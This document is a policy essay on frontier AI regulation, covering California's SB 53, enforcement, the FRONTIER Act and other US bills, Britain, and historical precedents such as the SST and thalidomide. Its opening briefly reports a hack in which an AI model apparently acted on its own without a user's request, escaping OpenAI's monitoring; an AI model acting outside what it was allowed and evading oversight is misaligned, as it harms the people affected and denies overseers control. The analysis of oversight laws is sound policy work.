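Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible, because the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that made critical harm more likely. Companies would have had 72 hours to report one. But OpenAI's staff didn't understand what had happened until July, and the company disclosed the hack soon afterwards, so the state might not have learned of it much sooner. The bill's yearly outside audits might have helped more, by finding weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring beforehand. Zoe Lofgren and Ro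 Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still prefers a federal law.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A company can therefore face questions about an incident it had no duty to report. But Bonta first had to learn of the incident, and he opened the investigation only after it was public.

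An earlier complaint shows how hard it can be to hold a company to its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. Under the relevant passage, which OpenAI had written, the requirement depended on how autonomous the model was. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

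California has announced no fine under SB 53. That could mean companies are obeying it, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. The law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion.

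New York can't enforce its law until January. In the EU, companies have had duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, so it has hardly had time to investigate and conclude a case.

### Britain without a law

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise more cautiously that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans. Ministers then postponed the bill, and more than two years after the election Britain still has no such law. In less time, California went from vetoing an AI bill to having an AI law in force.

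Waiting has spared Britain from having to rewrite or delay rules made too early. Its AI Security Institute tests some models before release, so British officials may understand them better than California's, who receive summaries. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation. If a company withdraws a model from testing, or refuses a request as Anthropic refused Byrne's, the government has no frontier AI law to enforce.

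### Remedies for slow lawmaking

Legislators can write a broad duty and leave the details to others. AEI argues that this suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, from security to internal use, but doesn't specify what level of safety is enough. A company can update its framework as models change, without new legislation.

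The EU also delegated technical details, with less success. Its high-risk rules depend on technical standards that explain how to comply, and these were not ready in time. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the rules partly so that the standards would be in place first. Legislators had finished their own work in 2024, so delegation moved the delay to another set of committees. The code of practice for general-purpose models went better. Its drafters published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it covers began, though Meta refused to sign it.

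A second remedy is a trigger that brings in stricter rules automatically. Suppose that in August 2025 a legislature had required outside inspections once any model solved half of the FrontierMath problems. Todd's forecast implied that no model would do so before 2027. One did by September 2026, and the inspections would have started on time even if the legislature had believed the forecast. Legislators only have to decide which ability would worry them, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

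A threshold based on test scores requires someone to run the test, though, and a company might not disclose the score of a model that it uses only internally. A test can also be a poor measure of what legislators fear. The thresholds in current laws avoid some of these problems by counting computing operations, which companies can't easily misjudge. But a smaller model may later match what only a huge one can do today. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models below its threshold may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass more laws.

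Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it. Congress did this with several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A serious drawback for AI is that opponents could end the law by blocking a vote to renew it. Legislators could reverse that advantage by having a stricter rule take effect on expiry, such as a ban on training larger models until they agree on a replacement. The companies would then have a reason to want a new law too.

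### Who controls the details

The main objection to delegation is that voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule, but not an official or company expert who writes one on the legislator's behalf. Legislators may even prefer to delegate because it gives them the "plausible deniability" that Fox and Jordan examine.

New York gave broad rulemaking powers to its Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. The department could respond to something like the Hugging Face hack by asking companies for more information, without waiting for a new statute. But a governor who disliked the law could appoint someone who wrote weak rules or none, and few voters would choose a governor on that basis.

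California's legislature kept more control. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Legislators must then pass any changes themselves. This addresses the democratic objection to letting unelected officials change the law, but makes updates much slower than if the department could make them itself.

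In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission's power to do this expires every five years unless they let it continue. Elected politicians therefore keep a veto without having to draft every revision. But a veto can become a formality. British ministers make thousands of rules under powers that Parliament has delegated, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979.

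Delegating to companies weakens democratic control most, because a company doesn't answer to the legislature the way an agency does. Agencies and companies also draw on the same small group of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A state that leaves the details to experts should expect some of them to move between government and AI companies, though this doesn't make their advice wrong.

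On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much computing power the largest developers may use to build more capable systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that these developers would also have to report each month how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and that independent experts would check the figures.

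California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI would restrict training and internal use in advance, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every three months, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The law could therefore keep up with the technology much better than one that legislators had to amend each time. But appointed officials would decide how fast some of the world's most valuable companies may develop AI, which is a far larger power than collecting reports.

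If the bill moves as fast as SB 53 did, it will take effect in January 2028, about thirteen months after its introduction. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and at that pace thirteen months would bring as much progress as more than two years did before. The legislature could shorten the wait by declaring the bill urgent with a two-thirds vote in each house, which would let it take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

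## The US Congress on AI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the US Congress can bind more of the leading AI companies than any other legislature. By early December 2026 it had passed no law setting conditions on how they train, use or release frontier models. It has acted faster on harms with identifiable victims. In May 2025 it made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue over such AI-made images, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

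Congress's best-known vote on AI regulation was about what the states could do, not what companies could do.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by one vote. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called *preemption*. It usually comes with a federal rule to replace the state ones, but this clause had none. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was in it.

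Supporters put the clause in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But everything in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so Senate supporters, led by the Republican Ted Cruz, tied the moratorium to broadband subsidies. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Supporters then offered to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

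The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause too, because by then it had clearly lost and supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. The vote imposed no duty on any company. Its main effect was to leave states free to regulate AI, and California enacted SB 53 about three months later.

Opposition from governors and other state officials probably mattered more than fear of voters, few of whom were following the dispute. State officials had an interest in keeping their powers and were watching Congress closely enough to notice the threat.

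### What the president did instead

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with listed laws, a form of pressure that senators had given up in July.

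An executive order can't cancel a state law. Either Congress has to override the law by statute, or the government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. But the order could still discourage a state legislature from regulating AI if it didn't want to pay for a lawsuit or lose a grant. The president thus got, without a vote by legislators, some of what Congress had refused to give him.

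A second order, in June 2026, set up a system in which companies can share some frontier models with the government before public release, so that agencies can check them for risks to national security and cybersecurity, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Taking part is voluntary. Officials may learn early of a dangerous model, but the order doesn't let them forbid its release.

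### The Great American AI Act

Two days after reporting on that order, Roll Call covered the first serious bipartisan attempt to write a federal law on frontier AI. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more members from each party, published a 269-page draft for comment before introducing a bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government that AI's risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of government (*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

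The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) took most of its safety rules from the state laws. It would require a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Its main addition to the state laws was outside auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. A federal centre would license them, and every six months they would check whether a company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. They would have access to unredacted records, which METR had at Anthropic only because the company agreed.

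Companies would also have 15 days to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody had been hurt. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which fell below California's threshold.

But no official could have delayed a model's release. The head of the federal centre could have demanded an extra audit, and the attorney general could have fined a company up to $1 million a day or asked a court to make it obey the reporting rules. A company that obeyed those rules could still have released a dangerous model, as it can in California.

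The duty to publish plans would also have applied for only two years unless Congress renewed it, because companies would have had a year to publish them and the section requiring them would have expired three years after enactment.

### The dispute over state laws

In return for the federal rules, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not have affected laws on how people use AI or laws that apply to every business. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to override mainly the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and was unsure about some other laws. For example, a state could still regulate what a chatbot offers to children, but perhaps not if complying meant training the chatbot differently.

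Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the state laws. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned a floor into a ceiling, because no state could go further when a new danger appeared. Trade unions and industry groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

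Supporters of a single national rule usually argue that companies can't follow fifty different ones. This worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak for frontier AI, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that the leading states are in effect already setting a national standard, and warns that the fight over preemption is distracting Congress from writing its own rules.

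The better argument for preemption is that a federal agency is more capable. It can see classified intelligence and hire more specialists than a state office can, and it could act for people in states that have no law. That supports giving the federal government more power, but it is not a reason to give states less. Companies may insist on preemption as a condition of their support, and legislators then have to decide whether the federal rules justify it. In June the Institute for Law & AI judged that the draft "should not be passed" as it stood, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

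### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft. It kept the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department and added a power to stop a model.

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. Anthropic's revenue in September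 was running at about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would take between 5% and 6% of it, though the threat of prosecution would probably worry executives more.

Two definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) determine how early the secretary could act. The Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A company's lawyers would surely argue that "imminent" means the disaster must be close.

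The second definition concerns training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more computing than a set threshold, the same one California uses. The secretary could clearly halt further work on a model that had passed the threshold, but a company might argue that a training run that had just begun didn't yet involve a frontier model.

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to assess them continually. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, welcomed this as a way to get "actual insight" into companies' internal use of models, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

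The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $20 billion, would pass if it were expected to bring $30 billion in benefits. Most of the benefits might go to the company and its customers, while the damage could fall on anyone. Developers also tend to expect enormous benefits from their models, so a verifier who accepted their forecasts could justify a great deal of risk.

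The bill handles secrecy better than the arrangement between Anthropic and METR did. Companies could redact trade secrets from the public version of an assessment, but officials could read the full version, and the department could review redactions that looked too broad. Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the secretary was using the power. Legislators could therefore question an official about a particular decision, which they can't easily do when agencies persuade companies informally.

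The FRONTIER Act still has several weaknesses. The official in charge of the rules could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act creates this official's post in a single line of its definitions. The secretary would appoint the official, so the Senate would lose its usual chance to question a nominee and extract promises. The secretary also works for the president, and nothing would force a secretary who disliked the law to issue an order.

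The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary nevertheless describes the clause as aimed at existing laws such as California's. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise companies might go a year without either, because their main federal duties would begin a year after enactment.

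Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called H.R. 9925 the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after that. In August, a release on the bill, reproduced by Capitol Releases, urged Congress to act "before the next major incident".

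The table compares these two texts with a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who want companies to put models through federal tests before release.

| Proposal | What an official could order before or during training | What an official could order before release | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | An extra audit | An extra audit | Head of a federal AI centre | Draft, June 2026 |
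| FRONTIER Act | A suspension, if the risk is imminent | A suspension, if the risk is imminent | Secretary of commerce | Introduced July 2026, no vote |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No power to stop it | No release without federal testing | Department of Energy | Introduced September 2025 |

The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier in development, but the government would have to show a danger before it could act. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the company wait even if nobody suspected a danger. That approach is safer for harms that nobody can foresee, provided that the tests can detect them.

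### House plans to keep state laws

Pressure to drop preemption grew after a summer of incidents with AI agents. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of allies, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted models examined before internal use as well as before release.

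House plans published after the election would keep stronger state laws in this way. On 19 November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They released only an outline, so there was no bill text for a committee to vote on. The same day, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

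A federal minimum would remove the safety groups' main objection and let states correct a weak federal law. It would also deny companies the main thing they hoped to get from a federal law. The sponsors may therefore have made their bills easier for Democrats to support and harder to get past Republican senators and the president.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

AI companies were also writing their own proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill's powers would apply only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER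 Act. Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was, and that passing it could leave Congress unwilling to do anything stronger.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

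The wait would govern when a company can start using a new model for research, which most laws don't regulate. A company that does so immediately may have a stronger model before anyone outside has finished testing the first. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 60 to 90 days now produces as much progress as four to six months did before. The rule would slow research without stopping it, because the company could keep using its older models. Congress would have to define "much stronger", and only someone with access to the company could tell whether it was obeying.

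Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. They may not accept all of the November proposals, but a law would bind their companies either way.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, saying that the company was spreading fear and that the resulting state laws hurt startups.

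Sacks has a point about the general danger that regulation can favor large companies. A rich company can pay for audits and lawyers that a small one can't, and regulators will depend on the leading companies for expertise. When several market leaders ask for the same rule, it makes sense to ask what they gain from it.

But the details don't fit the accusation well. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to companies that had spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so they would affect few startups. Amodei's wait would most affect the company with the strongest new model, giving its competitors two or three months to catch up. That is an odd rule for a market leader to want if it is trying to keep its lead. If Hashim is right, the October draft looks more like capture, because companies can gain as much from a weak law that blocks stronger ones as from a strict law that burdens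 their rivals.

Congress could adopt the plan's waiting period and inspections without deciding what Amodei's motives are. It could leave out whatever protects Anthropic, such as preemption or giving one friendly department sole authority. It would still have to get the bill past an administration advised by one of the plan's sharpest critics.

### After the election

The Democrats will run Congress after their victory in November, but President Trump can still veto any bill it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has overridden fewer than one in twenty vetoes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a reason for members to write lighter rules that the president might sign. On this view, the president will have more influence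 over the content of an AI law than the voters who changed the majority.

The next obstacle is the Senate filibuster, which lets 41 senators block almost any bill outside the budget by denying it the 60 votes it needs. The filibuster has protected companies from federal regulation, but it has also protected state AI laws, because a bill to preempt them needs 60 votes too. As long as each side can block the other's bills, companies face few legal constraints beyond the state laws.

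Committees can stop a bill even earlier. H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each of which can claim part of the subject. Committees also compete over which agency a bill puts in charge, because that affects who oversees the work later. Choosing the Commerce Department favours one set of committees, while Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department would favour another. Chairs who agree that AI companies should be inspected may still disagree about which committee should oversee the inspections.

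The new members also can't vote on laws until they take their seats on 3 January 2027, two months after the election. Until then the old Congress can pass laws, and members who have lost or are retiring can vote without worrying about the next election. All unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 will have to introduce it again.

If they did so in January 2027 and it became law by the end of July, which would be quick, its rules for companies' safety plans would be due in January 2028 and the plans themselves that July. Voters would see the first required plans about twenty months after electing a Congress in November 2026, and shortly before the November 2028 election. The emergency power might be available sooner, but the secretary would have to choose to use it.

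Investors apparently thought the election mattered anyway. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, links the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days, and thinks the election could bring tougher oversight and a federal standard. Oversight is the safer prediction, because a committee can hold a hearing without the president's signature or the votes of 60 senators.

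### Chips in the defence bill

Congress can also get around some of these obstacles through the National Defense Authorization Act, a bill authorising the armed forces' programmes that it has passed every year since 1961. Members don't want to vote against soldiers' pay, and the leaders of both parties work to find the 60 votes. Legislators therefore attach other measures that would probably never get a vote by themselves. A president who objects to one of them has to veto the whole bill to block it.

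President Trump vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the Great American AI Act would have amended. An earlier defence act, passed in 2018, gave the Commerce Department its permanent power to control exports of sensitive technology. The department has since used that power to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

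Chip controls suit this route because both parties worry about China, the armed services committees can treat chips as a military matter, and export limits don't restrict what American AI companies may build. They also control AI development in advance, but only by foreign laboratories, which can't train the largest models without enough chips.

A measure can be dropped from the defence bill as easily as it was added. In October 2025 the Senate's version included a rule giving American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, opposed the rule. The negotiators left it out of the final text, along with the preemption clause that Republican leaders wanted. Neither decision required a separate public vote, so a voter would have had trouble finding out who was responsible.

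In early December 2026, Congress was again considering stricter export controls on AI chips in the defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, Washington Sun, 2026). Putting the controls in the defence bill makes them politically harder for the president to veto, but legislators still prefer to have his agreement first.

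The same bill could carry rules for frontier AI, and the national security risks would be a reason to include them. However, the senior members of the committees that normally handle AI would probably have to consent. A clause added in the last weeks of negotiation also gets little scrutiny, and Greene's experience in the House shows that members can miss provisions in a long bill.

### Jensen Huang before the Senate

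On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned in November after reports about personal conduct and returned less than two weeks later, when the board said this posed no risk to national security.

The senators got one useful admission from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. Legislators who want stricter export controls no longer have to prove that the problem exists, and Nvidia will find it harder to argue that existing rules are enough. Huang also apologised for falling short of the company's standards of conduct.

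This was accountability by Bovens's definition, with embarrassment as the consequence. But the hearing didn't establish how many chips had reached China, who had sent them or whether Nvidia could have prevented it. Huang said the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The senators indicated their investigation would continue.

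The senators could demand documents, but they couldn't order Nvidia to track its chips, stop selling to a suspicious customer or replace its chief executive. Requiring tracking or blocking sales would take a law or an export rule, and the choice of chief executive was up to the board. Testimony is more reliable than a press release because lying to Congress is a crime, but senators can't learn something from a witness who truthfully doesn't know it. An executive also has little reason to investigate a problem thoroughly just before having to testify about it.

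Congress can check what it is told about chips more easily than what it is told about models. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and customs officers, rival sellers and journalists can find evidence of smuggling without Nvidia's help. Senators questioning the head of an AI company about an unreleased model would have few independent sources for checking the answers.

Promises made at a hearing do not bind anyone either. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models. Congress had not created the agency when he testified at another Senate hearing two years later, and this time he warned against making companies get government approval before releasing models.

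## Earlier technologies that legislatures restrained

Congress has set no conditions on frontier models, but legislatures have restrained other new technologies, in a few cases before anyone was harmed. Those cases are relevant to AI to the extent that the conditions that made early action possible also hold for AI.

### The supersonic transport

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to funding a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already planning Concorde, and American officials feared losing the market. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, compares the officials' reasoning to that of an arms race. They seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature, but saw no way out of the competition. The heads of the AI laboratories gave much the same reason in 2026 for not slowing down alone.

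Legislators knew about the main problems with the planned supersonic aircraft from the start. Any aircraft flying faster than sound makes a sonic boom, which people hear across a strip tens of miles wide along its whole route. Congressional hearings covered the boom and the engine noise between 1960 and 1963. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained. The planned aircraft then grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and its expected boom became about 50% stronger than those in the test.

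President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the American supersonic airliner programme in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it and tried to keep the reviews confidential. Congressman Henry Reuss got the papers from one review released before Congress voted that winter, but they changed few minds. The Senate voted 58 to 22 against removing the programme's funding, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*91st Congress > Senate > Vote 224*).

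Fifteen months later, on 24 March 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against spending another $134 million on two prototypes (the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* gives the sum). Supporters tried again in May and lost 58 to 37.

The evidence had changed much less than the politics. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, had run a league against the sonic boom from his home since 1967. Environmental groups made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 elections, and challengers attacked senators who had voted for it. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Clinton Anderson, one senator who switched sides, said his mail had run heavily against the aircraft. Garwin's report stayed secret, but he testified when committees asked, and told them that the aircraft would be as noisy as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality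 agreement with an AI company may not be free to testify in this way.

Voters got Congress to stop the American supersonic airliner before anyone had built it, although Soviet, British and French ones were already making test flights. But Primack and von Hippel think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. The vote didn't stop Britain and France, whose Concorde entered service in 1976.

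### A six-month pause in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genes from different species and grow the result in bacteria. In 1974 some leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that might create a dangerous organism. The next year, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on how work could resume.

Harvard then planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment. Several of its own biologists objected, and on 8 June 1976 a local weekly put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause on experiments at the top two containment levels, while less hazardous work continued, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council could vote just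 29 days after the article appeared because it needed no new law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to act against threats to public health.

The councillors had no reliable estimate of the risk, and eminent scientists gave them conflicting advice. They asked the city manager to set up a review board. He explained in a City of Cambridge letter (1976) that he had not filled it with biologists because the dispute was among scientists, and most people who understood it already had a view. He chose eight residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for documents. According to Cambridge Day (2026), they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would.

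The board recommended allowing recombinant DNA research with extra safeguards, and the city council agreed by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal safety guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules.

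The Cambridge case is good evidence that people without technical training can settle a technical question if they have time, documents and access to experts who disagree. Legislators considering frontier AI have access to such experts but to few of the relevant documents. Cambridge also controlled what happened inside the laboratories, whereas the towns that voted on data centres in 2026 could decide only whether to allow the buildings.

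The pause disrupted little research, which must have made it easier to accept. The Harvard Crimson noted at the time that extending it affected only MIT, because Harvard's new laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. The experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to them since, so the council acted before any harm but may not have prevented any. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, so the rules did not drive the industry away. Scheffler argues that companies came to value clear local rules because the rules reduced the business risk of public opposition.

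### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. These proposals became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (Baker Institute, 2019).

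At about 14 days, an embryo starts to form the layers from which the body develops. Researchers first kept an embryo alive in the lab for 13 days more than 30 years after the Warnock report, according to the British news site BioNews. Parliament had therefore banned keeping embryos past 14 days decades before anyone could do it, and no researcher had to give up existing work. BioEdge reported that Warnock believed the proposals passed Parliament only because they set an exact number of days, backed by criminal law.

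The Act was less timely for IVF itself, which British clinics had offered for twelve years with little regulation. Warnock thought the six years between the report and the Act gave the public time to get used to embryo research.

Computing thresholds in frontier AI laws are weaker limits than the age limit on embryo research, because smaller models can catch up with larger ones, while an embryo's age means the same now as it did in 1990. Even a good limit becomes dated, though. Britain's regulator recommended extending the embryo limit to 28 days, BioNews reported from a 2024 conference, but only Parliament can change it. Precise bans can also go wrong, and Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* gives the example of Germany, which made it a crime to alter human genes in a way that children would inherit. Researchers later proposed preventing some inherited diseases by moving the nucleus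 of a woman's egg into a donor's egg. The law probably forbade this too, although legislators had been worried about something quite different.

In the United States, Congress or the executive branch blocked federal money for research on IVF, and for much research on fetuses, for most of the period from 1974 to 1997. Private clinics carried on with their own money, outside the federal rules. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that by withholding funding, the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field. If Congress tried to control frontier AI by withholding research grants, the companies would likewise carry on outside its influence, since they don't depend on the grants.

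### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The sedative thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, distrusted the manufacturer's safety data and kept asking for more. By late 1961 the harm abroad was clear and the company had withdrawn its application, according to Global Health NOW.

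Kelsey was using a power that Congress granted in 1938, the year after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The law let the agency block the sale of unsafe drugs but did much less to regulate drugs still being tested. While Kelsey waited for data, about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial. A law that covers only the release of AI models would have a similar gap.

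Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress when the thalidomide disaster drew attention to it. Both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the FDA, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962, less than a year after the company withdrew. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the agency approved it. Under the old law, an application took effect automatically if the agency did nothing. The new law also tightened control over experimental drugs and required companies to report bad reactions.

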